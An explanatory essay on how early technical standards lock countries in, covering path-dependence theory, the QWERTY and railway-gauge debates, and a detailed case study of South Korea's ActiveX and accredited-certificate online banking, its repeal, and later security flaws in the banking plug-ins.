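# How early technology standards lock countries in, and whether early AI standards could do the same

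## What does it mean for a country to be locked into a standard?

A technical standard is an agreed specification that lets products work together or sets how they must perform. A railway's gauge, the distance between its two rails, is a technical standard, and so is the order of the letters on a keyboard. Shared standards let systems from different makers work together, which is called interoperability. For example, one country's wagons can run on another's track if both countries use the same gauge.

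Many standards are de facto standards, which prevail only because most people use them and were never chosen by a law or standards body. Others rest on a mandate, a legal or regulatory requirement to use them. Either kind can lead to lock-in, where users stay with a technology although a better one exists, because leaving is costly or needs coordination. The best-known national example is South Korea, where online banking depended for about twenty years on ActiveX, a Microsoft technology for running add-on programs inside the Internet Explorer browser.

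Accounts of lock-in often fail to separate three claims: that a country adopted a technology early, that its law required the technology, and that the country could not switch to another. Any of these can be true without the others. American households started buying Sony's Betamax video recorders in 1975, but within a few years most buyers had switched to the rival VHS format, so early adoption did not prevent an easy exit. A law that makes everyone drive on the left does not trap people in an inferior standard, since driving on the right is no better. The standard typewriter keyboard, the most disputed case in the literature, spread around the world without any law requiring it.

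### Old technology and real lock-in

A country that still uses an old technology is not necessarily locked into it. Suppose an old machine costs 6 per unit of output to run, while a new one costs 4 to run and another 3 to buy, for a total of 7. The owner does best to keep the old machine until it wears out and then buy the new one. The economic historian Douglas Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, calls this the most trivial way in which the past affects the present.

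More than half of the world's railway routes use a gauge of 1.435 metres, which the engineer George Stephenson carried over from horse-drawn coal tramways near Newcastle. The gauge has outlasted all of the original equipment because track and wheels wear out at different times and each replacement has to fit whatever remains. This is an example of path dependence, in which today's choices depend on the order of earlier events. Many railway engineers would choose a broader gauge if they could start again, but according to Puffert they do not think the gain would justify the cost of conversion. If they are right, it makes sense to keep the existing gauge even though a broader one would be better.

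Anyone who complains about lock-in has to show that a better alternative exists and that the gain from moving to it exceeds the switching cost, which is the money, effort and compatibility lost in the move. The result can depend on whether one counts the gains and costs of a single user or of all users together. For example, a new payment system might be worth 50 more to each user once everybody had it, while moving costs each user 30. If everyone moves together, each user is 20 better off. But a user who moves alone bears the cost of 30 and finds that no bank or shop accepts the new system, so each user is right to stay with the old one, even though this leaves all of them worse off than if they had moved together.

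A country's position can also change while its technology stays the same. Spain built its railways to a different gauge from France's, and the mismatch has become more expensive as Spain's economy has become more integrated with the rest of the European Union. Puffert reports that Spain has put off converting because of the estimated cost of 5 billion dollars. To judge whether Spain is locked in, one would also need to know how much a common gauge would be worth.

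### How a small lead becomes permanent

A product has a network effect when it becomes more valuable to each user as others adopt it or build for it. Where network effects are strong, newcomers look first at the installed base, meaning the users, equipment and software already committed to a technology. Arthur modeled the result in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), and his 1989 version became the standard reference.

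In the model, users arrive one at a time and must immediately choose technology A or technology B. They know what each technology is worth to them at that moment, they keep what they choose, and nobody owns or promotes either technology. Suppose half of the users value A at 10 and B at 7, and the other half value A at 7 and B at 10. Each adopter of a technology adds 1 to its value for everyone who arrives later.

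At first people follow their tastes. To a user who prefers B, A is worth 7 plus the number of people who already have A, and B is worth 10 plus the number who already have B. Once A leads by more than 3 adopters, even this user is better off choosing A. From then on everyone chooses A, its lead grows with each new user, and B never recovers. If seven of the first ten users happen to prefer A, its lead of four is enough to cause this.

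Which technology wins is a matter of luck. If the two kinds of user arrive in random order, the lead moves up and down at random until one technology is 4 adopters ahead and wins. This is certain to happen eventually. With these numbers, it takes sixteen adopters on average, and A and B each win half the time. Someone who knew every user's tastes but not the order in which they arrived could predict that one technology would gain a monopoly, but not which one.

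The model also shows why small subsidies stop working once one technology is far ahead. When A leads by 4, a subsidy of 2 on B would still persuade the next B-lover to choose it. When A leads by 50, the subsidy has to exceed 47. Arthur concluded that governments would struggle to keep two such technologies alive, because a small subsidy to the losing one has no effect and a large one swings the whole market the other way.

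A mandate immediately creates a lead that chance would take time to build. Suppose the law requires the first twenty users to take A, and parliament then repeals it. The twenty-first user prefers B but still takes A, because A is now worth 27 to that user and B only 10. Repeal does not change this comparison, which depends on the size of A's lead and not on how A got it. The mandate also means that an official, rather than chance, decides which standard leads, and the official may choose well or badly.

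In this example, though, nobody could call A the wrong winner, because the two technologies are mirror images. To show that users could settle on something worse, Arthur used a different set of payoffs in the 1989 article, in which all users have the same tastes but B improves faster with use:

| Earlier adopters | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of A to the next user | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 19 |
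| Value of B to the next user | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 16 | 19 | 31 |

The first user chooses technology A because it is worth 10 to them and B is worth only 4. That adoption improves A slightly, so the second user chooses it too, and B never gets a start. Although each user chose sensibly, after ninety adoptions they get 19 from A, when B would have given them 31 if it had been adopted as often. *Invisible Hands Versus Invisible Advisors* (Greenstein, 1994) notes that the first buyers also have an outsized influence on a standard, and their needs may be quite unlike those of the majority who come later.

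### Why people who all want to leave may stay

In Arthur's model, users choose once and never reconsider. Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner's *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (1985) is about firms that already share a standard and could move to a new one.

Their first result is that firms with full information all switch to a new standard if they unanimously prefer the change. Suppose ten firms decide in turn, and each knows that all of them would rather share the new standard than the old one. If the first nine have switched, the tenth will too, because it doesn't want to be left alone with the old standard. The ninth firm can predict this, so it switches if the first eight have. The same reasoning applies to each earlier firm, back to the first, which switches knowing that the rest will follow.

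The result no longer holds if each firm knows how much it wants the new standard but can only guess how much the others do. A very keen firm will switch regardless, but a lukewarm firm will wait for others to go first, because it might end up alone on the new standard. If all the firms are lukewarm, they all wait, even though each would be better off if they all switched. Farrell and Saloner called this excess inertia. Greenstein describes the same waiting in computer and telecommunications markets, but also notes that it stops once a new network passes a certain size, and adoption can then be remarkably quick.

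The firms here hold back because each doubts that the others will switch, a problem separate from the expense of new equipment. A government is well placed to remove this doubt by setting a date for everyone to change. It can also prolong the doubt by leaving people unsure whether an old requirement will ever be dropped.

### The keyboard dispute

The most famous attempt to find real-world lock-in concerns the QWERTY keyboard, named after the first six letters of its top row. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces the layout to Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer whose early typewriter jammed when neighbouring typebars struck in quick succession. Sholes rearranged the keys to reduce the clashes, and the arms maker Remington took over manufacture in 1873. The layout still had little hold on the market at the start of the 1880s, when the United States had hardly more than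 5,000 QWERTY machines. Rival designs soon did away with typebars, and some offered an "Ideal" keyboard whose main row held ten letters that can spell over 70 per cent of English words.

Touch typing arrived in the late 1880s, and its teachers taught it on Remington's layout. David identified three conditions that then locked the layout in. A machine is of little use unless its layout matches the one the typist has memorised. Any layout becomes cheaper to use as more people share it, because employers find typists more easily and typists find jobs more easily. And a trained typist cannot easily unlearn the skill. Manufacturers could rearrange keys at little cost, so they adapted their machines to the typists. Between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of machines without typebars began to offer QWERTY as an option. Employers also had little reason to pay for retraining, since a typist could take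 the new skill to another firm.

This explains how a keyboard might win for reasons other than merit. David went further and wrote that competition had driven the industry "prematurely into standardization on the wrong system". The better system he had in mind was the layout that August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey patented in 1932. He reported that US Navy experiments in the 1940s had shown that retraining typists on it paid for itself within ten days.

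*The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) disputed this evidence and found "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY is inferior to Dvorak. Liebowitz and Margolis considered the experiments favouring Dvorak dubious, and the ergonomic studies they preferred put its advantage at between 2 and 6 per cent, too little to cover the cost of retraining typists. Puffert, who has sympathy for both sides, cites the ergonomics specialist Donald Norman's estimate of nearer 10 per cent, but accepts that switching would cost more than it gained. He also notes that Liebowitz and Margolis never answered David's account of how QWERTY won. They argued that rival manufacturers could have trained typists themselves, but offered no evidence that any did so early enough to affect the outcome.

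QWERTY is therefore a fair example of how a lead in trained users can decide a contest between standards, but it does not prove that people are stuck with one they ought to abandon.

Other evidence from ordinary markets points the same way. Betamax had the American home market almost to itself for two years before VHS went on sale in the summer of 1977. VHS machines could record for four hours, long enough for a football game, compared with two for Betamax. Within months they were outselling Betamax, and by the middle of 1979 the ratio was more than two to one. Network effects helped VHS once it was ahead, but they had not protected Betamax's early lead. According to Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021), a blog post defending QWERTY, Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan looked for lasting attachment to an inferior product in laboratory markets and found none. Their subjects were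 free to choose either product, a freedom that a mandate removes.

### Three degrees of path dependence

In 1995 Liebowitz and Margolis extended their criticism from the keyboard example to the theory behind it. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, they complained that economists were using one term for three quite different situations.

In first-degree path dependence, an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm, because the path is as good as any other. The side of the road on which people drive is an example. In the second degree, the choice turns out badly, but nobody could have known that at the time. People may regret the outcome, and it may be expensive to change, but they made no error that better arrangements would have prevented. In the third degree, people fail to take a better path even though it is known and feasible, and its benefits exceed all the costs of reaching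 it. Only the third degree, they argued, is a market failure, and they knew of no convincing case of it.

They had a theoretical reason to expect few, since somebody stands to profit by leading people to a better technology where one exists. In Arthur's table, users will choose B from the start if they can foresee that many others will adopt it and if early adopters share in the later benefits. If early adopters do not share in those benefits, everyone will want to go last, and something outside the table, usually an owner of the technology, has to get adoption going. The first hundred adopters in the table would gain 1,450 in total from A and 1,750 from B, so a company with rights over B can afford to pay early users more than a company with rights over A.

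Arthur's model assumes there are no such owners. This assumption fits video recorders poorly, but it fits railway gauges better because nobody owned them. The argument from foresight is weaker still. Builders of early local railways did not foresee a continental network, and a company can hardly promote B on the basis of payoffs that nobody knows. Puffert's main reply is that most of the interesting cases involve poor foresight, and that classifying them as second-degree path dependence does not make their costs small.

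David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'*, considered the third degree nearly incoherent. It describes people who stay where they are despite knowing that they would gain from a move, even after paying every cost of organising it, but rational people would already have moved. The critics found the serious problem rare because they had defined it so that it could hardly occur. David used "lock-in" to mean a stable position, whether good, bad or indifferent, that a system will not leave until an outside force changes the conditions. He added that a high cost of escape is no comfort when a different early decision would have avoided that cost. David's argument is the stronger one on this point, at least for anyone who still has the early decision to make.

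The critics' test is still useful for governments because it puts the burden of proof on anyone who says that a country has the wrong standard. That person should be able to name a feasible alternative and show that switching is worth the trouble, including the work of administering the change.

### When the law holds the standard in place

Most of the case against lock-in depends on buyers and sellers being free to act. The owner of a better technology can then cut prices, sign up partners and pay people to switch. These tactics are much less effective when a standard is mandatory. A bank that must use a certain security program gains nothing from a free copy of a superior one, unless it is willing to run both. In a dictionary entry on path dependence, Margolis and Liebowitz (1998), who dispute lock-in claims, judged that claims of lock-in to inferior outcomes had no empirical support "in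 private markets", but conceded that "in nonmarket contexts less is known".

British coal wagons illustrate how a country can be locked into an old standard. Well into the twentieth century, British railways hauled coal in small, badly braked wagons, many of which belonged to the collieries. Under older government rules that protected wagon owners, the railways had to carry even antiquated wagons at set rates or pay heavy compensation, and they would have saved little until a large share of the fleet had been replaced. Puffert reports the historian Peter Scott's estimate that modern wagons under railway control would have cut operating costs by about 56 per cent and earned society a return of about 24 per cent. The railways' own return was too low to justify the investment. Britain replaced the wagons only after it nationalised the railways and the mines following the Second World War.

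Another historian, Van Vleck, disputed the size of the loss, defending the small wagons as a cheap way to deliver small loads. Scott also did not work out what changing the rules would have cost. But the mechanism is clear enough. Regulation kept the private reward for change below the benefit to society, so the profit motive, on which Liebowitz and Margolis rely, did not bring change about.

Their three degrees also apply to law, but a mandate can move from one degree to another. A legislature that requires the best technology of its day, and cannot know what will come later, has made at worst a second-degree mistake. Once a better technology is in use abroad and the gain from switching clearly exceeds the cost, each further year under the old rule is third-degree, because a known and feasible remedy exists. A single body can apply that remedy, so in that respect lock-in by law should be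 easier to end than lock-in by habit, where millions of users would have to agree.

Two things make it harder in practice to leave a standard set by law. First, governments sometimes deliberately make arrangements hard to change, to hold the parties to a political bargain, as the economist Oliver Williamson observed in a passage that Liebowitz and Margolis cite. The wagon owners' rights look like such a bargain. Second, repeal lifts the ban on alternatives but leaves in place the installed base, the obstacle in Arthur's arithmetic, so a country may need a coordinated move as well as a new law.

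Lawmakers can avoid part of the problem by writing technology-neutral rules, which state the required result and leave the technical means open. For example, a rule can require every bank to verify a customer's identity to a given level of certainty but leave sellers of better methods free to compete. Network effects can still lock users into whatever method most banks pick first, but a bank can try another one without breaking the law.

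## Why did South Korean online banking depend on ActiveX for so long?

South Korea built its online banking in the late 1990s, when US export rules kept strong encryption out of browsers distributed abroad. *On the Security of Internet Banking in South Korea* (Kim, Huh and Anderson, 2011) reports that the rules limited encryption keys to 40 bits, and later to 56. A machine that tries a billion keys per second can try all 1.1 trillion possible 40-bit keys in about 18 minutes. The same machine would need about 10 billion trillion years to try every 128-bit key.

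Korean officials did not want banks to rely on such short keys. In 1998 a government agency produced SEED, a cipher with a 128-bit key, as the national standard for secure online commerce. No browser supported SEED, so banks delivered it as a plug-in, which is software that adds functions a browser lacks. Kim Tong-hyung (2009) reported in *Korea Paying Price for Microsoft Monoculture* that customers could at first add SEED to Internet Explorer through ActiveX or to its rival Netscape through a different plug-in system. Netscape then lost its users, which left only ActiveX.

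South Korea's need for its own cipher, the original reason for the plug-in, lasted only about two years. The United States relaxed its export rules in January 2000, and Microsoft offered 128-bit encryption worldwide that year in Internet Explorer 5.5, as Park (2023) notes in *The Pitfalls of the Certificate-Based User Authentication Scheme on Korean Public Websites*. Browsers could then protect a connection to a bank without a plug-in, using a protocol called SSL (later TLS), and banks in most other countries relied on it. Korean banks kept the plug-ins anyway, and the legal system around them lasted until 2020.

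By 2000 the plug-ins also handled digital signatures. A customer who signs digitally has a private key, which they keep secret, and a matching public key that others can use. The software uses the private key and the text of a payment order to compute a string of digits that nobody without the key could produce, and the bank checks the string with the public key. A certificate is a file that ties the public key to a named person. Banks began issuing their own certificates in 1998, according to Daehak Kim (2017). A 1999 law created the accredited certificate, which only state-licensed bodies could issue.

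### What happened when a customer logged in

A browser normally confines a web page to a sandbox, a closed area from which the page can exchange data with its own server but cannot freely open files on the disk or watch other programs. Korean bank pages needed this access to files and other programs, and an ActiveX control could provide it because it ran on Windows with much the same powers as any installed program.

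When a customer tried to send money online in about 2008, the bank's page first checked whether the computer had the required programs, of which Park says there were usually about five per website. If any were missing, the page sent the customer to a download page. The customer could not reach the login until all the programs were running.

One of the programs is a firewall, which monitors data going in and out of the computer to stop malicious software from sending stolen details to a thief during the session. A web page could not do this because it has access only to its own traffic. It also could not replace the virus scanner, which has to read files all over the disk.

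Next the customer types a password, which a hidden program called a keylogger could record before it reaches the browser. To prevent this, the keyboard protection encrypts each keystroke in the device driver, the low-level software through which Windows reads the keyboard, and passes it to the bank's page. *Too Much of a Good Thing* (Yun, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) explains that browsers deliberately block web pages from accessing drivers, and that the Korean programs had to get around this barrier to work.

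On Windows XP, a customer's certificate and its encrypted private key were two files in a folder called NPKI. An ordinary web page could not open that folder, so the bank's site used an ActiveX control to open it, decrypt the key with the customer's password and sign the login request.

To make the transfer, the customer also needs a printed card with 30 or 35 four-digit numbers. The bank typically asks for the first two digits of one number and the last two of another. Five mistakes in a row lock the account. This step doesn't require access to the computer. The control then uses the private key again to sign the transfer.

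These layers shared a weakness, though together they look more secure than the simpler logins common elsewhere. Anyone who could copy the folder and record the password could sign as the customer. Kim and colleagues cite a 2008 government survey of 849 people, of whom only 1.8 per cent kept the key on a hardware device such as a smartcard. About 63 per cent protected it with a password identical or similar to one they used elsewhere. Kim and colleagues also describe two hackers in China who used keyloggers to steal 450 million won (about 386,000 dollars) from 86 Korean accounts. The firewall ran only while the customer was banking, so malware could wait until the customer logged off to send out what it had collected.

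All this made online banking slower and more troublesome for customers. When Kim and colleagues recorded logins at two Korean banks and one British bank, the Korean logins took between six and seven times as many packets of data. They also surveyed 80 people who had used both Korean and foreign online banks, and 56 of them preferred the foreign service. The other 24 preferred the Korean one, most commonly because it felt more secure. The respondents were volunteers, and a second survey found that people who had used both were younger and better educated than most, so the result is weak evidence of Korean opinion as a whole.

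### What the law required

Park argues that Korean law required certificates, and that ActiveX came from the way officials and companies carried out the rules. The legal texts mostly support him. Many accounts instead hold that the law made ActiveX compulsory. Techdirt's *South Korea Still Paying The Price For Embracing Internet Explorer* (2012) repeats this claim. Ross Anderson, one of the three researchers who studied the banks, also wrote of an "ActiveX mandate" in *I'm from the Government and I'm here to help*, a 2012 post on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper.

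The *Digital Signature Act* (1999) gave a signature made with an accredited certificate the force of a handwritten signature or seal wherever another law required one. Its articles on signatures and licensed issuers mention no browser or plug-in, and Article 7 forbids issuers from unjustly discriminating against users. The original Korean text did define digital signatures by one technology, the two-key method described above. Parliament broadened this definition at the end of 2001 and added that the parties to a deal could agree on the effect of other kinds of digital signature.

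Keechang Kim, a Korea University law professor who led the Open Web campaign for open standards on the Korean web, nevertheless traces the whole problem to the 1999 Act. In an article for Standards University, he argues that it shut out every rival technology, because no other signature, however secure, could satisfy a legal requirement to sign. But the Act did not force banks to use accredited certificates, because the advantage it gave them applied only where a statute required a signature. For an ordinary transfer, a bank and its customer could agree on something else. Blythe (2006) adds that a companion law of 1999 recognised several forms of electronic signature.

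The government and the financial supervisor pressed banks to use accredited certificates. In March 2001 the Ministry of Information and Communication announced that fifteen banks had agreed to replace their own private certificates with accredited ones. The banks also had their own reason to agree, because their private certificates had no legal effect under the Act and they had to compensate customers for losses, whereas the licensed issuer would pay under the new system. But the change was slow, and by mid-2002 banks had issued about 10 million private certificates and only 2 million accredited ones.

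The Financial Supervisory Service then set dates in its *Plan to Expand the Use of Accredited Digital Signatures in Finance* (2002). Banks were to stop issuing private certificates on 1 September 2002 and to use only accredited ones after May 2003, while stockbrokers were to start in January 2003. The plan described these dates as a recommendation, but banks can seldom ignore their supervisor's recommendations. Banking practice therefore narrowed soon after Parliament's broader definition, in effect from April 2002, had made the law more open to other technologies.

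The rules became stricter after June 2005, when a thief used a keylogger to steal from an online bank account, the first such case in the country. The authorities revised the supervisory regulation in 2006. According to Park, the revision formally required accredited certificates in electronic financial transactions, and Yun and colleagues report that it also made security programs such as keyboard protection compulsory. The regulator's English notice, *Regulation on Supervision of Electronic Financial Transactions Taking Effect January 1, 2007*, describes user authentication as required "as a rule", with exceptions for cases such as trivial amounts.

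These rules did not have to name ActiveX to make banks use it. A bank that must protect its customers' keyboards cannot do so from a web page, so it needs a plug-in. When nearly all of its customers use Internet Explorer, it has little reason to write a second version for other browsers. ActiveX therefore became a de facto standard as a result of security requirements, and parliament could not have ended its use just by removing its name from the law.

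Park also blames poor supervision. The licensed issuers should have supplied customers with software that the supervisor had reviewed. Instead, each bank bought plug-ins from security companies and passed them on to its customers. When two websites required different versions of the same plug-in, some customers had to remove one version to use the other.

### Early success

The system had advantages. Customers could use one accredited certificate at every bank and, in time, for dealings with the government, whereas each private certificate had worked only with the bank that issued it. The number of accredited certificates rose from 30,000 in 2000 to 11 million in 2005 and 24 million in 2010. Online banking also grew quickly, from 23.4 million users in 2004 to 35.8 million in 2007, according to *새로운 전자금융거래법에서의 전자금융사고 대응 방안*, a Korean study of electronic banking accidents.

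South Korea also rose in the United Nations survey of electronic government, from fifteenth place in 2001 to fifth in 2005. It ranked first from 2010 to 2014 and then stayed in the top three until 2020. The share of citizens who used online public services grew from 41 per cent in 2007 to 89 per cent in 2020. Park, a severe critic of the certificates, accepts that having almost everyone on the same software helped online services spread early.

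It is harder to say how much of this was due to the certificates. The government was also building a broadband network, and the share of Koreans online rose from 7 per cent in 1998 to 81 per cent in 2008. Share trading offers a rough comparison, because online trading grew rapidly before most brokers used digital signatures. The Ministry of Finance and Economy (2002) put the online share of stock trading at 25.4 per cent in 1999 and 66.6 per cent in 2001, yet in mid-2002 only four brokers used accredited signatures for it. Many Koreans were evidently willing to trade online without a certificate. The 10 million private certificates also show that online banking was popular before the supervisor set its dates.

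Park (2012) argues in *The Web Accessibility Crisis of Korea's Electronic Government* that good early results discouraged officials from following later international standards. The officials' accessibility scores also gave them little warning of problems with the websites. The average score for government websites, meant to show how easily people could use them, rose from 72 out of 100 in 2005 to 95 in 2010. But the score barely reflected whether a site worked in browsers other than Internet Explorer, and many sites still blocked people who used those browsers.

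### Was the cipher the trap?

Reliance on Internet Explorer was not peculiar to South Korea at first. Park gives these figures for its share of desktop browsing, in per cent:

| | 2004 | 2008 | 2010 | 2015 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | over 99 | over 99 | 94 | 68 | 13 |
| United States | 91 | 73 | 52 | 28 | 6 |

The American figures for 2004 and 2008 match the worldwide figures in Park's earlier paper, so they may not be purely American, but the gap clearly widened either way. In 2004 Internet Explorer's share was about 8 percentage points higher in South Korea than in the United States, and many programmers wrote only for that browser. By 2010 the gap had grown to 42 points, because Americans had moved to Firefox and Chrome while most Koreans had stayed with Internet Explorer. Windows lasted even longer, still running on 96 per cent of Korean desktop computers in 2015.

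Koreans also had trouble moving to newer Microsoft products. When Windows Vista came out, many banking and shopping plug-ins did not work properly on it. In 2009 Internet Explorer 6, a browser from 2001, still had close to 60 per cent of the Korean market, compared with less than 25 per cent worldwide. Kim Tong-hyung found companies reluctant to test and rewrite their ActiveX pages for later versions.

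The SEED cipher alone does not explain the dependence on ActiveX, because other browsers could add it. In an early study of internet banking without Microsoft software, the Korean researchers Han and Lee (2006) added SEED to the open-source browser Mozilla and built a simulated bank where customers could log in with a certificate and sign transactions. Both the cipher and the certificate could therefore work outside Internet Explorer, provided that the bank's website supported them.

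Real banks did not cooperate. Mozilla later built basic SEED support into its software, but its working notes, *PSM/Korean Financial Transactions*, still describe Korean online banking as working only in Internet Explorer because it relied on an ActiveX control. The developers noted that extending SEED support would be easy, but they still had to find out what else the control did and whether a replacement would need official approval, and to decide whether Firefox should trust certificates that traced back to the Korean government.

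The combination of certificates and plug-ins therefore kept the banks dependent on ActiveX, and replacing the SEED cipher would not have changed that. Browsers have a store for certificates, but the Korean system kept them in a separate folder that only its own software used. The banks' web pages used functions that existed only in the plug-ins. From 2007, the supervisory rules also required protection that no browser could provide.

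Channy Yun, who led the Firefox community in South Korea, thought the country had missed its best chance to move away from ActiveX in about 2002 or 2003, when the technology was still used mainly for certificates. Each later security problem brought another plug-in. By 2009, he told Kim Tong-hyung, so many programs relied on ActiveX that "we don't know where to start". ActiveX's lead grew much as a technology's lead does in Arthur's model, except that much of the installed base consisted of fixes for earlier parts of that base.

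Critics of lock-in claims ask whether there was a feasible alternative, and in this case there was a good one. Park notes that Korea's national airline required a certificate to book a flight leaving from South Korea but accepted a password over an ordinary secure connection for flights from other countries, so it plainly knew how to sell tickets without the certificate. However, neither Park nor Kim and colleagues estimated the cost of converting every bank and public website, and that cost rose with each new plug-in. The case for calling this a third-degree error, one with a known and worthwhile remedy, is therefore strongest for the years just after 2000.

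### Why the courts and the 2010 rule changed little

Open Web asked the Korea Financial Telecommunications and Clearings Institute, which issued the certificates for banking, to support other browsers. In 2007 it sued the institute under Article 7 of the Digital Signature Act, which banned unjust discrimination. The Supreme Court ruled against Open Web in 2009, holding that the institute could lawfully refuse to serve Firefox users because they made up less than 1 per cent of the total.

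This reasoning was circular, because Firefox had so few Korean users partly because it was useless for banking. At the end of 2008 it had 19 per cent of the world market but 0.8 per cent of the Korean one, according to Park's 2012 paper. The Korean figure probably also understated demand, since Kim and colleagues' second survey found that about half of the respondents who had also used foreign banks chose a browser other than Internet Explorer for everything except banking. But a single bank could still decide, as the court had, that a version for so few customers was not worth the expense.

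Smartphones made the problem harder to dismiss, because early iPhone owners in South Korea could not use their phones to bank or shop on the web. In 2010 the government changed its rules, which had let companies use other methods only for small purchases. The Korea Times (2010) reported that companies could now use those methods for internet banking and for purchases above 300,000 won (about 249 dollars at the time), and that a special committee under the Financial Supervisory Service would discuss the technology.

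The rule permitted alternatives in principle, but a bank still needed approval for each one. Anderson complained two years later that officials had set up an approval procedure but had not approved anything. In a study of the certificate requirement, Jeong (2013) wrote that companies still could not use other methods at the end of that year because none had been approved. In 2012, 84 per cent of 200 major websites still used ActiveX.

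A quicker committee might still not have persuaded many banks to change. The state had endorsed the certificate, whereas a bank that proposed another method had to win approval for it and risked the blame if it failed. Certificates also shifted losses away from banks and towards customers, who could not replace the system. The ministry had promised in 2001 that the licensed issuers would compensate customers, but according to Park, both issuers and website owners could disclaim responsibility when a thief misused a certificate, and the customer was likely to bear the loss. Keechang Kim complained that judges usually accepted the banks' argument that the victims had been grossly negligent.

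The issuers had little reason to improve the certificate either. The main ones served separate markets, the clearings institute serving the banks and a company called Koscom serving the brokers, so a customer who disliked the certificate could not switch to a competitor.

### From a television coat to repeal

A television drama made the problem a national issue in 2014. *My Love from the Star* was a hit in China, and many Chinese viewers wanted to buy the coats worn by its heroine, Cheon Song-yi, from Korean online shops. Many could not pay because they had trouble obtaining accredited certificates and installing the plug-ins. Koreans had complained about the same obstacles for years, but now the country could see that it was losing exports. The president held a meeting on regulatory reform in March 2014, and the government began to work seriously on the problem.

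An October 2014 amendment to the *Electronic Financial Transactions Act* prohibited the authorities from forcing financial companies to use a particular technology. In 2015 the regulator dropped the requirement to use accredited certificates in electronic financial transactions, so a bank could choose another method without first persuading a committee that it was as good as a certificate.

Microsoft's decisions probably did more to remove ActiveX itself. Its new browser, Edge, was released with Windows 10 in 2015 without ActiveX support. That year Google also removed Chrome's older plug-in system, the other familiar way to run such software in a browser. Korean websites could no longer count on ActiveX surviving, whatever the law required. This was the kind of outside force that David thought necessary to end a lock-in.

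Many sites replaced their ActiveX controls with separate programs that customers had to download, and kept the same login procedure. The number of certificates rose from 34 million in 2015 to 47 million in 2020, even though banks no longer had to use them. In 2018 a new government under Moon Jae-in set out to remove plug-ins from all public websites, and in early 2021 it announced that 99 per cent of them were gone.

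The 1999 privilege was the last part of the system to go. In May 2020 the National Assembly revised the Digital Signature Act, with effect from 10 December. According to Asiae's report on the new rules, the revision abolished the categories of accredited certificates and government-designated issuers. The old certificates remained valid but lost their special status, and their issuers had to compete. By July, banks were already rushing to develop their own certificates, much as they had in 1998 (Lee 2020, Korea Times).

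## What remained after South Korea dropped the legal requirement?

From 2015, South Korean law no longer required banks to use the accredited certificate, keyboard protection and firewall, but most banks kept requiring them under their own rules. Yun and colleagues distinguish the first generation of this software, which ran on ActiveX and was required by law, from a second, which began in 2015 and is required by each company's own policy.

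Once ActiveX was gone, the makers of the programs needed another way around the browser's sandbox. They rebuilt their products as small servers that run on the customer's computer, because a browser can exchange messages with any server, including a local one. When a customer opens the bank's website, a script on the page sends a message to the program. If the program doesn't respond, the customer has to download it, as in 2008. If it does, the page can use it for the jobs that the ActiveX controls used to do.

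The change helped customers somewhat, because the new programs also work with Chrome and other browsers. But customers still had to install the programs before they could bank. Yun and colleagues also found government services that still used ActiveX and sent people back to Internet Explorer.

### Why the design conflicts with the browser's protections

Browsers treat every web page as possibly hostile, but the Korean programs have to trust web pages because pages control them. Keyboard protection, for example, would garble ordinary typing if it stayed on, so it has to stop when the customer leaves the bank's site, and only the page can signal when that happens. A hostile page that manages to reach the program can also turn the protection off.

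A program can check which website a request comes from, but it does so outside the browser's sandbox, where the check is easier to defeat than the one a browser makes for its own extensions. The programs also start with the computer and listen for requests all day, so they can be attacked even when the customer is not banking.

The programs also put encrypted connections at risk. A browser accepts a website's security certificate if an authority on the computer's trusted list has vouched for it. No ordinary authority will vouch for a server on a customer's computer, so each program adds its maker's authority to the list. Anyone who obtains the maker's secret key can impersonate any website to that computer. Yun and colleagues extracted one such key and used it to sign a certificate for google.com. Five of the seven programs they studied left the authority on the computer after customers uninstalled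 them.

The makers probably had a good reason for this in 2015, when browsers blocked secure pages from opening unencrypted connections, even to the same computer. Major browsers have since lifted that restriction for local connections, but the makers have kept the workaround.

### The 2023 attacks

In early 2023 the security researcher Wladimir Palant published a series of articles on the programs. Yun and colleagues cite the series as the main earlier work on the second generation. Palant showed that a keyboard protection program could itself record what people typed. He used the term "mandatory spyware" for another program, which collects details of a customer's computer to help banks spot fraud.

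North Korean hackers were using the same kind of software to spread malware. In March 2023, South Korea's National Cyber Security Center told users to update INISAFE, a certificate program, and in June it told them to update another, MagicLine. In November, the center and Britain jointly warned about North Korean supply chain attacks, which reach victims through software they already trust.

Yun and colleagues write that the 2023 attacks compromised 61 institutions and more than 10 million computers. The second figure probably counts the computers that had a vulnerable program installed, since 10 million compromised computers would be about one for every five South Koreans. Even so, it indicates why the software attracted attackers. A flaw in an optional program exposes the people who chose to install it, but these programs ran on most of the country's computers, including those in government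 agencies.

### Nineteen flaws in seven programs

The attacks prompted Yun and colleagues to examine seven programs that top-tier banks required. They watched how the programs responded to web pages, took the code apart, and fed some of them malformed data to see whether they would crash. They found 19 vulnerabilities, ten of which let an attacker switch off or get around a protection. Four exposed the customer's identity or details of the computer, two leaked secret keys, and two let an attacker use keyboard protection to record keystrokes. The last one let a malicious web page run its own software on the customer's computer.

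The researchers reported their findings to government agencies and the makers in early 2024 and waited until after May 2025 to publish so that the makers could fix the programs. They say the makers have patched all 19 flaws, but their detailed account shows that in several cases a maker only restricted access to the faulty function, so a stronger attacker might still reach it. The makers of the keyboard programs admitted that one flaw was in the design, but said they could not remove the function because existing bank websites relied on it.

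### How widely people had installed the software

Of South Korea's 17 top-tier banks, 13 told customers that they had to install the programs. The researchers were able to log in without them at two of those 13 and at the other four banks, so 11 banks actually required the programs for logging in.

The researchers also surveyed 400 people, whose ages and sexes matched those of Korean internet users. Of the 378 who banked online, 97 per cent had installed the software, and the rest were unsure. Among all 400, 59 per cent said they did not understand what it did. Only 15 per cent knew that the programs run all the time, and nobody identified the function that most of the banks required, which collects details of the user's computer.

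Because people may not remember what they have installed, the researchers also checked the computers of 48 volunteers. They found an average of nine such programs on each, though one computer had 24 and two had none. More than half of the volunteers had versions from 2022 or earlier. The volunteers were recruited through a university notice board and social networks, and 44 of them were in their twenties, so the average of nine does not reliably represent the country. The larger survey is better evidence of how common the software is, though it relies on self-reports.

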